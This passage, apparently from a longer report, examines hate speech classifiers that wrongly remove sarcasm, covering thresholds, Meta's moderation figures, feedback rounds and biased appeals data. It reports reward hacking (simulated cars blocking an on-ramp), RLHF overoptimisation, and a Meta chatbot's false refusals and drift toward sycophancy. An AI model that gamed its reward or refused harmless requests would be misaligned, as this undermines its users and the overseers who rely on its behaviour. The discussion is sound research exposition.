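Only one in a hundred posts on the invented platform is hateful, so even a small error rate on the harmless posts produces more flags than the hateful posts do. The audits can't supply a realistic precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) because half the posts in the datasets that Hartmann and colleagues used were hateful.

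The overall false positive rate can stay about the same while the rate on sarcasm rises. Suppose an update halves the false positive rate on ordinary posts to 0.5% and raises the rate on sarcasm to 30%. The model now wrongly flags 4,700 + 15,000 = 19,700 posts, so the overall rate is still about 2%, but the platform removes 5,000 more harmless sarcastic posts. The platform would have to measure the rate on a separate sample of harmless sarcasm to notice the change.

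### Choosing the threshold

How many wrongful flags a platform should accept depends on how bad it considers each kind of mistake. Gans's threshold rule follows from comparing the average harm of removing a post with that of leaving it up. Let $p$ be the probability that the post is hateful, $c_{\text{FP}}$ the harm of removing a harmless post, and $c_{\text{FN}}$ the harm of missing a hateful one. The average harm is $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}$ if the platform removes the post and $p\,c_{\text{FN}}$ if it leaves it up, so removal is less harmful once $p$ exceeds $c_{\text{FP}}/(c_{\text{FP}}+c_{\text{FN}})$. If missing a hateful post is four times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. A post at this threshold has an 80% chance of being harmless, so among such posts the platform accepts four wrongful removals for each correct one. A threshold of 0.95 makes sense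 only if a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a miss.

The rule also explains why a platform might set a lower threshold for human review than for automatic removal. Sending a harmless post to a reviewer wastes a little of the reviewer's time, which is less harmful than the author losing the post. This justifies the lower threshold, as long as the reviewer can recognise the joke.

A threshold set by weighing wrongful removals against missed hate speech works only if the estimated probability $p$ is accurate for the kind of post in question. A model trained on labels from raters who misread sarcasm might give a harmless joke a probability of 0.6 when the right figure is close to zero, and the platform would then remove it. Raising the threshold may save some jokes, but it helps more with harmless posts that have lower scores. Suppose a higher threshold on the invented platform cuts recall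 from 90% to 60%, the false positive rate on ordinary posts from 1% to 0.2%, and the rate on sarcasm from 20% to 15%. The total number of wrongful flags falls by about half, from 19,400 to 9,380. The number of wrongly flagged jokes falls by a quarter, to 7,500, and jokes now make up 80% of the mistakes.

Whether that change is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful removal. If they are equally bad, the total harm, counting each wrongful removal as 1, falls from 20,400 to 13,380. If a miss is four times as bad, the total rises from 23,400 to 25,380, because the model now misses 4,000 hateful posts instead of 1,000.

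### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta decided to require higher confidence before removing posts. Zuckerberg said the company's filters took down "a lot of content that they shouldn't" and called the change a trade-off (Truth on the Market, 2025). Meta relaxed its hate speech rules at the same time, so the change wasn't a clean test of a higher threshold. According to Kayyali, Meta also planned to stop scanning for less severe violations and act on them only after someone reported them.

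Meta's own figures suggest that its moderation mistakes have fallen. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, one or two removals in ten may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. It had raised thresholds, added layers of review in some cases and switched off automated systems that made too many errors. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

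The number of mistakes can fall without the filters becoming much better at judging posts. Social Media Today objected that a company removing far less content will make fewer mistakes, and Meta did report acting on less content across a range of policy areas. Suppose a platform used to remove 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and now removes 40, 4 of them wrongly. Its mistakes have fallen by 73%, but its precision has risen only from 85% to 90%, and its correct removals have fallen from 85 to 36.

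Precision is the better figure for judging the filters, and Meta began to publish it later that year. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), worldwide precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are between almost nothing and about 12 points better than the estimate for December 2024, but the comparison is rough because the earlier estimate left out large spam attacks and the later reports may have counted differently. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

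Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure and one wrong removal in ten can both be true, because the first is a share of everything users posted and the second is a share of everything Meta removed. Neither gives the false positive rate for sarcasm, and the precision figures are averages over everything from nudity to terrorism. They also depend on who decides that a removal was wrong. If Meta's reviewers misread a joke as hate speech, its removal counts as correct.

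Any harm from the change is harder to establish. Meta estimates how much of the content on its platforms breaks the rules, which it calls prevalence, and reported that this stayed steady for most kinds of violation. In early 2025, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the second increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the steady figures are misleading because the new rules changed what counts as a violation. A hateful post that the rules now permit no longer adds to prevalence, however many people see it. Later figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Meta said that some increases in the third quarter of 2025 were largely due to changes in how it trained reviewers, which affected the labels on its samples.

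Outside groups have reported much worse results. In a test by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, Instagram removed only 11 of 150 reported accounts and 8 of 103 reported posts, leaving about 93% in place, according to Jewish Insider (2026). The accounts and posts had links to white supremacist networks, terrorist organisations or sellers of Nazi merchandise. Meta told JNS, a news agency, that it had removed more than two-thirds of them before the ADL published its report and that some had not broken its rules. The test is directly relevant to Meta's decision to rely more on user reports, but the removal counts include no comparable figure from before 2025, so they can't show how much the change made things worse.

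According to OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, claims that abuse of American lawmakers tripled and links the increase to Meta's new policies. The timing fits, but political events could also have increased the abuse, and Meta had changed its rules and scanning along with its thresholds. Even if the policies were responsible, the increase would not show how much of the abuse a lower threshold would have caught, or how many harmless posts it would have removed.

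## How repeated rounds of feedback are meant to correct the error

A platform that finds its model removing jokes can label those jokes correctly and train the model again. Developers expect to do this many times, because each new model makes new mistakes and people keep posting new things. One cycle is called a feedback round, and for the taxi-driver joke it would go like this:

1. The platform deploys the current model, which removes the joke.
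2. Someone finds the error. The author may appeal, or a reviewer may come across the joke in a sample of removed posts.
3. A rater who can see the thread labels the joke harmless.
4. The platform adds the new label to the old ones and retrains the model.
5. It tests the new model on old and new cases, and deploys it if it does well on both.

*Civil Society in the Loop* (Pustet, Steffen et al., 2025) describes a planned round of this kind for a tool that helps civil society groups monitor extremist Telegram channels. Users would mark wrong labels as they read, and their corrections would be used both to retrain the classifier and to test it. The researchers expect users to mostly report labels they disagree with, so the corrections would give little evidence of where the model is right. Users will also contradict each other, and someone will have to settle those cases. The tool is still a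 prototype, so there are no results yet.

The test in the last step has to include old cases because a model can lose one ability while gaining another. *Hatemoji* (2021), a project on hate speech written with emoji, accepted a new model only if it handled the newest posts and still did well on the text-only posts from earlier rounds.

A round of feedback corrects an error only if someone notices the error, the new label is correct, and the new labels carry enough weight to change what the model has learned. Even when the first two conditions are met, meeting the third can take a long time.

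### How many rounds it takes

In the running example, single raters called 300 of the 500 harmless sarcastic posts hateful, and a model that recognises such posts learned to score them 0.6. Suppose that each round brings in 25 more jokes, all correctly labelled, and that every label counts equally. After $k$ rounds the model's score for jokes is

$$p_k = \frac{300}{500 + 25k}$$

The score is exactly 0.5 after four rounds and 0.48 after five. The model removes anything that scores 0.5 or higher, so it removes every joke until the fifth round and none after that. If a platform checked after three rounds how many jokes were being wrongly removed, it would see no improvement and might give up, even though the score had already fallen to 0.52.

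The right threshold is 0.2 for a platform that considers a missed hateful post four times as bad as a wrongful removal. At that threshold, the jokes do not stay up until the forty-first round, which is almost three and a half years at one round a month.

The new labels may also be wrong. If the people who supply them misread a share $e$ of jokes, the score becomes

$$p_k = \frac{300 + 25ek}{500 + 25k}$$

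and moves towards $e$ as the rounds go on. New raters with the same 60% misreading rate as the old ones leave it at 0.6 for ever. (Taking a majority vote among them would push it up, since more than half of them are wrong.) Raters who misread 40% of jokes get the score below 0.5 in the twenty-first round, but never below 0.4. Even a misreading rate of 10% doubles the wait at the lower threshold, from 41 rounds to 81.

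A platform can speed this up by counting each new label several times. If each counts five times, the score drops below 0.5 in the first round and below 0.2 in the ninth, but any mistakes among the new labels also count five times. The platform can also correct old labels. If it finds and fixes 25 of the 300 wrong ones each round, the score drops below 0.5 in the third round and below 0.2 in the ninth, because each fix removes a "hateful" label as well as adding a "harmless" one. But the wrong labels are hard to find, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from right ones.

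This correction assumes that the model can recognise harmless sarcasm. If hostile wording were its only feature, the new labels would lower its score for all 10,000 posts. With 9,800 "hateful" labels at the start, the score would fall below 0.5 in the 385th round, and the model would then leave up all the hate speech along with the harmless sarcasm.

### Choosing which posts to label

Raters can label only a small share of what people post, so the platform has to choose which posts to send them. A common method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the posts with the least certain predictions, usually those with scores closest to 0.5. This would work well in the running example, where the jokes score 0.6 and the hateful posts score 1, so the jokes would go to the raters first.

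The method works there only because the original raters disagreed with each other. If 95% of them had misread a deadpan joke, the model would score it 0.95, and uncertainty sampling would select posts scored nearer 0.5 instead. Randomly sampling removed posts catches such confident errors, but raters then spend most of their time reviewing correct removals.

In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) searched directly for confident errors. They ran a German hate speech model on a million sentences from newspapers, which rarely publish hate speech, so nearly everything the model flagged was likely to be a mistake. Raters checked 3,227 of the 8,056 flagged sentences, starting with those the model was most confident about, and only 48 were labeled hateful in the end. A platform could try the same with a forum known for harmless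 satire, as long as somebody checked that it was harmless.

The other approach is to have people write posts that fool the current model. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did this over four rounds with 20 trained writers. They began with a model trained on about 469,000 posts from 11 older datasets. Writers typed in posts, saw at once whether the model had judged them correctly, and adjusted their next attempts. Other writers checked the labels, and experts settled disputes. After each round of about 10,000 posts, the researchers trained a new model for the writers to attack. The table shows the share of posts that fooled it:

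| Round | Harmless posts | Hateful posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 49.2% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 35.1% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 31.7% | 27.7% |

The models improved most on harmless posts, where the error rate fell by almost two-thirds. The overall error rate barely changed between the third and fourth rounds. These figures are hard to compare across rounds. Vidgen and colleagues think they understate the progress, because the writers became more skilled. But half the posts in rounds two to four were slightly altered copies of other posts, such as a hateful post made harmless by replacing "black people" with "the local council". The writers made these changes without seeing how the model classified the new versions, so it was probably less likely to get them wrong.

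Fixed test sets give a better comparison, and they show that the first round of new data made the model worse on some tests. The researchers trained the second model on the old datasets plus the first round's posts, each counted five times. On test posts from that round, its macro F1 (a score out of 100 that weighs hateful and harmless posts equally) was 90, against 45 for the first model. On test posts from the third round, it scored 63, against 66 for the first model. It also did worse than the first model on the harmless posts in *HateCheck*, the functional tests described earlier, getting 67% of them right. The first round's posts were 65% hateful, which may have taught the model to flag too much.

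Later rounds, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, corrected this. The fourth model got 95% of *HateCheck*'s hateful posts right and 93% of the harmless ones, partly because the writers' instructions for the second round targeted some of the same weaknesses that *HateCheck* tests. *HateCheck* has no test for humour, so these results don't directly measure how the model handles sarcasm.

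The German project shows the opposite imbalance. Goldzycher and colleagues started with the model from before their first round and added 800 training examples from one round at a time. One round, of newspaper sentences that were almost all harmless, lowered detection of implicit insults to a group by 31 percentage points, from about 75%, and of direct threats by 27 points. Another round, in which nearly three-quarters of the examples were hateful, raised detection of implicit insults by 23 points. A mixture of 800 examples from all four rounds raised it by 3 points.

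This matters for a platform that learns from appeals, because every successful appeal supplies a harmless post. Retraining only on those posts would be like training on the newspaper sentences. The model would remove fewer jokes, but it would probably also miss more hate speech, especially veiled hate speech. Each batch therefore also needs new hateful posts, including sarcastic ones.

### Retraining a reward model

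When a policy is trained against a reward model, feedback rounds are also meant to reduce overoptimisation, which happens when the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model's training data did not cover. Having raters compare outputs from the latest policy adds those outputs to the next reward model's training data.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the other reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the comparisons and a new policy against that reward model.

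Of the choices compared for carrying out the rounds, the most important was what to do with old comparisons. Keeping all of them and adding the new ones gave better results than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample from all the batches, but it makes the training set grow every round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not an adequate substitute when the models were small, but it worked almost as well with larger ones.

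The choice of starting policy for each round also mattered. Going back to the original policy every round was the safest option. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, because a policy that had overoptimised once was hard to recover. In those runs the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though retraining the reward model on the policy's bad outputs had improved the feedback. By then the policy's outputs varied too little for training to correct it.

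With the best choices, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round. A policy that moved far from its starting point got negative gold scores after one round but positive ones after four. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every method.

The gold model acts as the rater in this experiment, and its judgements count as correct by definition. The rounds of feedback brought the reward model closer to those judgements. If real raters misread jokes, the same procedure would produce a reward model that agrees with their misreading more and more reliably, even on unusual outputs.

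### Repairing an existing reward

Training a new reward model each round discards whatever the old one had right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead keep the flawed reward and learn a correction to add to it:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + g$$

The old reward in the experiments was a hand-written formula. In a traffic simulation, for example, the designers wanted short journeys, but the formula rewarded self-driving cars for a high average speed. The cars learned to block the on-ramp so that no other cars could join the motorway and slow the traffic down.

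In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which need not be good. Here the reference policy imitated ordinary drivers. A preference for the ordinary drivers reveals that the reward overrates blocking the ramp. The method then fits $g$ by minimising

$$L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{old}} + g) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\overline{\big(g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big)}_{\text{right}} \;+\; \lambda_2\,\overline{g(\text{preferred})^2}_{\text{wrong}}$$

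The term $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for failing to predict the preferences. The bars are averages over pairs of behaviours, A and B, that the old reward ranked correctly or incorrectly. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changing the rewards of pairs that the old reward ranked correctly. For pairs it got wrong, the $\lambda_2$ term discourages raising the reward of the preferred behaviour, so the method mostly lowers the reward of the other one. This suits rewards that are too high for some bad behaviour, which is how most rewards of this kind go wrong. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over the rounds, so that the method can still fit the preferences if the old reward was wrong in some other way.

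If raters who saw only the taxi-driver joke preferred removing it by 60 to 40, the old reward for removal would be 0.41 higher than for leaving it up. If raters who see the thread prefer leaving it up by 80 to 20, removal should instead score 1.39 lower. The correction for removing such a joke would then be about −1.8, and the scores for openly hateful posts would stay as they were. As before, this is possible only if the model can tell the joke from an attack. Otherwise both get the same score, and the pressure to fix the joke's wrong ranking conflicts with the penalty for changing the attack's correct one.

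Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic simulation, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a small game about watering tomatoes. After two corrections, it did better than every alternative in three of the four tasks and matched the best of them in traffic. No alternative did better by the end. One alternative also added a correction to the old reward, but chose which pairs to compare by uncertainty. Even with the new penalty terms, it needed more comparisons than the full method in every task except traffic. This fits the weakness of uncertainty sampling described above, since a reward can be wrong about blocking a ramp even where its uncertainty is low.

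The researchers simulated the preferences from the true reward, with some random noise, and used between 361 and 6,241 of them in each round. They say collecting that many from experts would have cost too much. In the insulin task, training a policy for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed all of the fault.

### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

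*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, gives the fullest account of feedback rounds with real users. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed these versions between January 2024 and April 2025, with the public launch in July 2024, between the seventh and eighth versions.

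After deploying a version, the team collected conversations from users and internal testers, filtered them for privacy and safety, and removed near-duplicates. Trained raters then compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Each time, they also noted whether a reply refused a harmless request or repeated a stock phrase. The team trained new reward models on the comparisons and used them to train a new chatbot, then ran automatic tests on it and gave it to a random group of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions tested after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the chatbot) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it when they did).

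False refusals, the chatbot's counterpart to wrongly removed jokes, fell from over 20% of replies to under 5% on prompts from real users. On internal prompts, they rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, when the team had made the model too cautious, and ended at around 20%. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting because this and other relapses disappeared within a few versions. But the team was measuring the faults that the process corrected. It asked raters about false refusals in every round and counted them with automatic tests in every version. A moderation model would need an equally specific check for harmless sarcasm.

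A team that looked only at the figure for real users' prompts would have thought the problem nearly solved.

#### What users' reactions were good for

The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, leave a thumbs-up or react in some other way. It decided against using them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and then rewarded the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
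- Users tended to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was saying thank you or good night. The researchers link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
- A user who was already pleased with earlier replies was more likely to approve of the latest one, whatever its quality.

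Ratios differ in much the same way in moderation, where some communities report far more posts than others and a model could learn to recognise the community. The team kept the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up, but only as extra scores when choosing example replies for training.

#### Version 12

Version 12 was the only one that clearly failed. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. When real users tried version 12, breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Its use of emoji had also risen sharply.

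The researchers concluded that they had overoptimised against the reward model for user traffic. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat anything above 65% as a warning, and watch for disagreement between the win rates on the two kinds of traffic. The next three versions kept to these limits, and engagement rose again. The limits are still a guess because they are based on one failure, but the disagreement was visible before the live test and is easy to check. Moderation has no easy equivalent of the live test, because time spent on a platform doesn't show whether its model has misread a joke.

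Changing the reward did not always change the behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emoji could not raise the score. The chatbot's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. It was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so the researchers had to clean up the training prompts as well.

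#### Old feedback and noisy tests

Reward models went out of date quickly. The team collected batches of comparisons in September, October, November and December 2024. A model trained on the batches collected so far predicted the choices in later batches only 56–62% of the time for recorded conversations and 50–55% for live chats (chance is 50%). Once the model had trained on part of a batch, its accuracy on the rest rose to 72–74% for recorded conversations and 61–67% for live chats. Its accuracy on older batches held up after training on newer ones. The chatbot and its users had both changed between batches, and the study does not separate their effects.

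Recent prompts were also more useful for training the chatbot. Starting from the same model, the team trained one copy on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The copy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth.

The team first picked the prompts with the lowest average reward, on the theory that they were the hardest. This brought in four times too many romantic and role-play conversations, because the reward model gave long conversations low scores regardless of quality. The team then switched to prompts for which the chatbot's replies varied widely in score.

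In another experiment, three raters judged each of a set of comparisons. With training, the reward models' accuracy stayed at 59% when the researchers tested them on one randomly chosen rater's answers, but rose from 67% to 71% on comparisons where all three raters agreed. The models could learn from single labels, but those labels were too noisy to reveal the improvement. A platform that used single labels for its test at the end of a round could therefore correct its model's errors and see no progress. Testing on unanimous labels solves that problem for random errors, but not for deadpan jokes that nearly every rater misreads.

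The company was reporting on its own product, and its goal was engagement, which is easier to measure than whether a removal was right. The week-long tests with random groups are good evidence that most of the new versions were more engaging. The evidence that the rounds themselves fixed false refusals is weaker, because the company did not compare the chatbot with one developed another way.

### When language and users change

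A platform would need feedback rounds even if it once had a perfect model. Words change meaning, as when "gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult in Britain, and events give people new things to joke about and new groups to attack. According to *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful words over more than a century, earlier research consistently found that hate speech classifiers get much worse on posts from long before or after their training data.

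*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models for this, using Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones.

Much of this decline may come from hateful posts becoming rarer rather than from language. When they are rarer, precision falls even if the model is as good as before, and F1 falls with it. FLAN-T5-small seems to have labelled every post harmless, so its scores show the share of posts that really were harmless, about 50% in 2017 and 71% in 2022. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years. Its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%, which could be chance in a dataset of 3,000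 posts spread over six years.

The study's other experiment is stronger evidence that new words cause mistakes. The researchers replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined one, such as "doomscrolling", keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models then classified more than 10% of the sentences differently, and GPT-4o did so for 9%.

Training on earlier rounds of adversarial data did not protect models against either kind of change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four models, each trained on more of the posts by Vidgen's writers than the last. The model trained on only the first round did slightly better on the Reddit posts than the other three, and its classifications changed less often when a new word appeared. Posts written to fool one model at one time apparently cannot replace recent posts.

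*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites findings that people's judgements of abusive language also shift from one labelling session to the next. The paper's own experiments used simulated raters whose accuracy rose or fell over time, and the model was a better judge than the rater at some points and a worse one at others. If raters become stricter, a new batch of labels can undo the corrections in an earlier one even if nobody made a careless mistake.

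Some of the change is a response to the model. Vidgen and colleagues observe that people on real platforms often look for ways to get hateful posts past a classifier, much as the writers in their study did. Sarcasm is an obvious way to do this once a platform has trained its model to leave jokes up.

Suppose a model can recognise sarcasm but can't tell harmless sarcasm from sarcastic hate. The platform has 500 harmless jokes and 200 sarcastic attacks, all labelled correctly. The model scores every sarcastic post 200/700, or 0.29, so at a threshold of 0.5 it leaves all of them up. People who want to attack a group notice that sarcasm gets through, and the number of sarcastic attacks grows to 600. After the next retraining, the score is 600/1,100, or 0.55, and the model removes all 1,100 posts, including the 500 jokes. If the attackers then go back to other methods, the score falls and the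 cycle can start again, even though each model fits its labels as well as it can.

Real models do somewhat better. In *SarcasTraps*, GPT-4.1 could partly separate sarcastic hate from harmless sarcasm. But the model that wrongly flagged the fewest jokes also missed the most sarcastic hate, and a platform that tested only for false positives would have chosen it. It is unclear how fast real users would switch to sarcasm. Vidgen's writers changed their approach within a round, but they were paid to do so and could see the model's classification of every attempt.

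## Errors that never come back as feedback

A feedback round can correct only the errors that somebody notices. Once a platform has removed the taxi-driver joke, nobody can reply to it or defend it. Its author may be the only person who knows it is gone, so the mistake is discovered only if the author appeals. By contrast, anyone who sees a post that is still up can report it. This is selective feedback, meaning that whether a decision receives feedback depends on factors connected with the decision or the user.

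Suppose one author in ten appeals against a removal, and one viewer in a thousand reports a hateful post. If 1,000 people see a hateful post that the model missed, the chance of at least one report is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, while the chance of an appeal after a wrongly removed joke is 10%. A platform that retrains on reports and appeals will therefore find a much larger share of its missed hate speech than of its wrongly removed jokes, and the next model will probably remove more posts.

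### What the appeals leave out

Suppose a platform has removed 1,000,000 posts as hate speech. It was right about 900,000 of them, but 50,000 were harmless sarcasm and 50,000 were other mistakes, such as news reports that quoted a slur. One in ten authors appeals. Reviewers restore 90% of the other mistakes that are appealed but only half of the appealed sarcasm, because they misread many of the same jokes.

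| | Wrongly removed | Appealed | Restored | Share of errors that come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sarcasm | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5% |
| Other mistakes | 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9% |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7% |

Sarcasm accounts for half of the errors but only about 36% of the corrections, so a team that set its priorities by successful appeals would treat it as the smaller problem. The team would also overestimate the model's accuracy, because 7,000 reversals in a million removals is only 0.7%, while the true error rate is 10%. Sarcasm's share of the corrections would be even lower if people appealed less often over a one-line joke because they cared less about losing it than a long post. If only one joke author in twenty appealed, that share would be 22%.

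The next training set depends on how the platform treats errors that appeals did not reveal. If it assumes that every removal without a successful appeal was right, it labels 47,500 of the 50,000 jokes hateful, and a model that can recognise such jokes learns to score them 0.95. The raters in the running example produced a score of only 0.6, so this platform would have done better to ask them and ignore the appeals.

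Even a platform that trained only on posts a reviewer had rechecked could keep removing every joke. Reviewers rejected half of the joke authors' appeals, so half of the rechecked jokes get a second "hateful" label. In the earlier calculation of feedback rounds, new labels that are wrong half the time lower the score towards 0.5 but never below it, so the jokes never fall below a removal threshold of 0.5.

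Rejected appeals can be mistakes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, posted a TikTok video in which one of its staff gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok's automated systems flagged the video for "violent and criminal behaviour", and TikTok removed it and rejected Full Fact's appeal. After Full Fact published *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), TikTok reinstated the video and confirmed that it had made a moderation error. Full Fact never learned whether a person had reviewed the video. Until Full Fact complained in public, the removal would have counted as correct in TikTok's appeal records, though one case can't show how common such errors are.

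### Why more feedback of the same kind does not help

If the hypothetical platform made ten times as many removals, it would restore 25,000 jokes instead of 2,500. Those jokes would still make up 5% of the jokes it had removed and 36% of its corrections.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general difficulty using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Anyone testing whether a model would make better bail decisions therefore has outcomes only for the defendants judges chose to release, who differ from those kept in jail. Some of the differences, such as a defendant's behavior in court, may not be recorded in the data.

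One solution, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The model then selects the riskiest of them to detain, until the share still released is as small as a stricter judge's. The researcher can then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. A platform that applies one model at one threshold to every post can't use this method, because it has no more lenient set of decisions to start from.

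The usual way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to examples that were less likely to be included. A wrongly removed joke has a 5% chance of being restored, so each restored joke would count 20 times, and 2,500 restored jokes would represent all 50,000 that were wrongly removed. But the platform can calculate the 5% only if it already knows how many jokes it wrongly removed. A deadpan joke that no reviewer would restore has no chance of being included, so weighting can't correct for its absence. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew.

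De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps in the feedback with experts' decisions in cases where experts consistently decide the same way. This assumes that the consistency comes from knowledge, which is reasonable for some doctors but not for reviewers who consistently mistake deadpan jokes for hate speech. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the method only for evaluation when nobody knows whether the consistent decisions are right.

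Missing feedback distorts testing as well as training. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve. Suppose the invented platform tests a new model on its old removals and again counts every removal without a successful appeal as correct. A model that rightly left up all 50,000 jokes would appear to have made 47,500 mistakes.

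Mistaken post removals are easier to check than mistaken bail denials. A court can never find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a platform can keep a copy of a removed post and have someone read it again.

### What successful appeals can still prove

Appeals are a poor estimate of how many posts a platform wrongly removes, but they can still give a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work out when this minimum is valid. All three work at Meta. Let $D$ be the number of automated removals in a batch, $F$ the unknown number of wrongful ones, and $R$ the number that the platform reversed on appeal. Each reversal is an admission that one removal was wrong, so

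$$R \leq F$$

It makes no difference who appeals. If only the angriest tenth of authors complain, $R$ is further below $F$, but it cannot rise above it. The same holds for a count taken before all the appeals have arrived. The argument does need some assumptions about the records:

- Every reversal belongs to a removal in the batch, and no removal counts twice.
- The reviewer had the same evidence and context as the original decision, and applied the same content rules just as strictly.
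- A reversal means that the removal was wrong under those rules. It was not a gesture of goodwill.
- If the platform compares the result with a target, it set that target beforehand and meant it to apply to this batch.

Since some reversals will break the third assumption, Agarwal and colleagues let a share $\varepsilon$ of them be unwarranted. The minimum number of wrongful removals becomes $(1-\varepsilon)R$, and the platform has missed its target if

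$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,R}{D} > b$$

where $b$ is its error budget, the share of removals that it allows to be wrong. In their illustration, a platform with a 3% budget makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000. The budget allows 30,000 mistakes. The platform has therefore missed its target unless more than 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were unwarranted. It would know this after about 64% of the successful appeals had come in, because by then the count would have passed 30,000.

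Confirmed reports put a similar limit on recall. If the platform removed another 140,000 posts only after users reported them, it had first missed at least 140,000 hateful posts. Even if all 1,000,000 other removals were right, recall could be no higher than 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This calculation is easier to get wrong, because the million must include every hateful post that the platform removed by any other route.

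For sarcasm, the minimum can be far below the true error rate. The invented platform reversed 0.7% of its removals, well within a 3% budget, although 10% were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues insist that such a result is no evidence of good moderation. For instance, if a platform lets authors appeal only 2% of removals, reversals cannot exceed a 3% budget, and the platform should call the check uninformative.

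The assumption about equal evidence causes another difficulty. Suppose the model removed the taxi-driver joke after seeing only the entry, and a reviewer restored it after reading the title. The reviewer had new context, so under the second assumption the restoration is a new decision and does not count towards $R$. The minimum therefore leaves out errors caused by missing context, even when the appeal succeeds.

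A platform could also pass the check by granting fewer appeals, which would reduce $R$ without correcting any wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want outsiders to set the rules of the check in advance. Their work is theoretical, and they did not test it on records from Meta or any other platform, so nobody yet knows how often a platform's reversals would exceed its target.

### When the model, the reviewer and the auditor misread the same joke

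The reviewers who decide appeals and the auditors who check a sample of removals usually work from the same content rules and training as the raters who labelled the model's data. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if all three groups share a misreading, the audit will overstate precision, the number of reversals will fall, and nothing will show that the check has failed.

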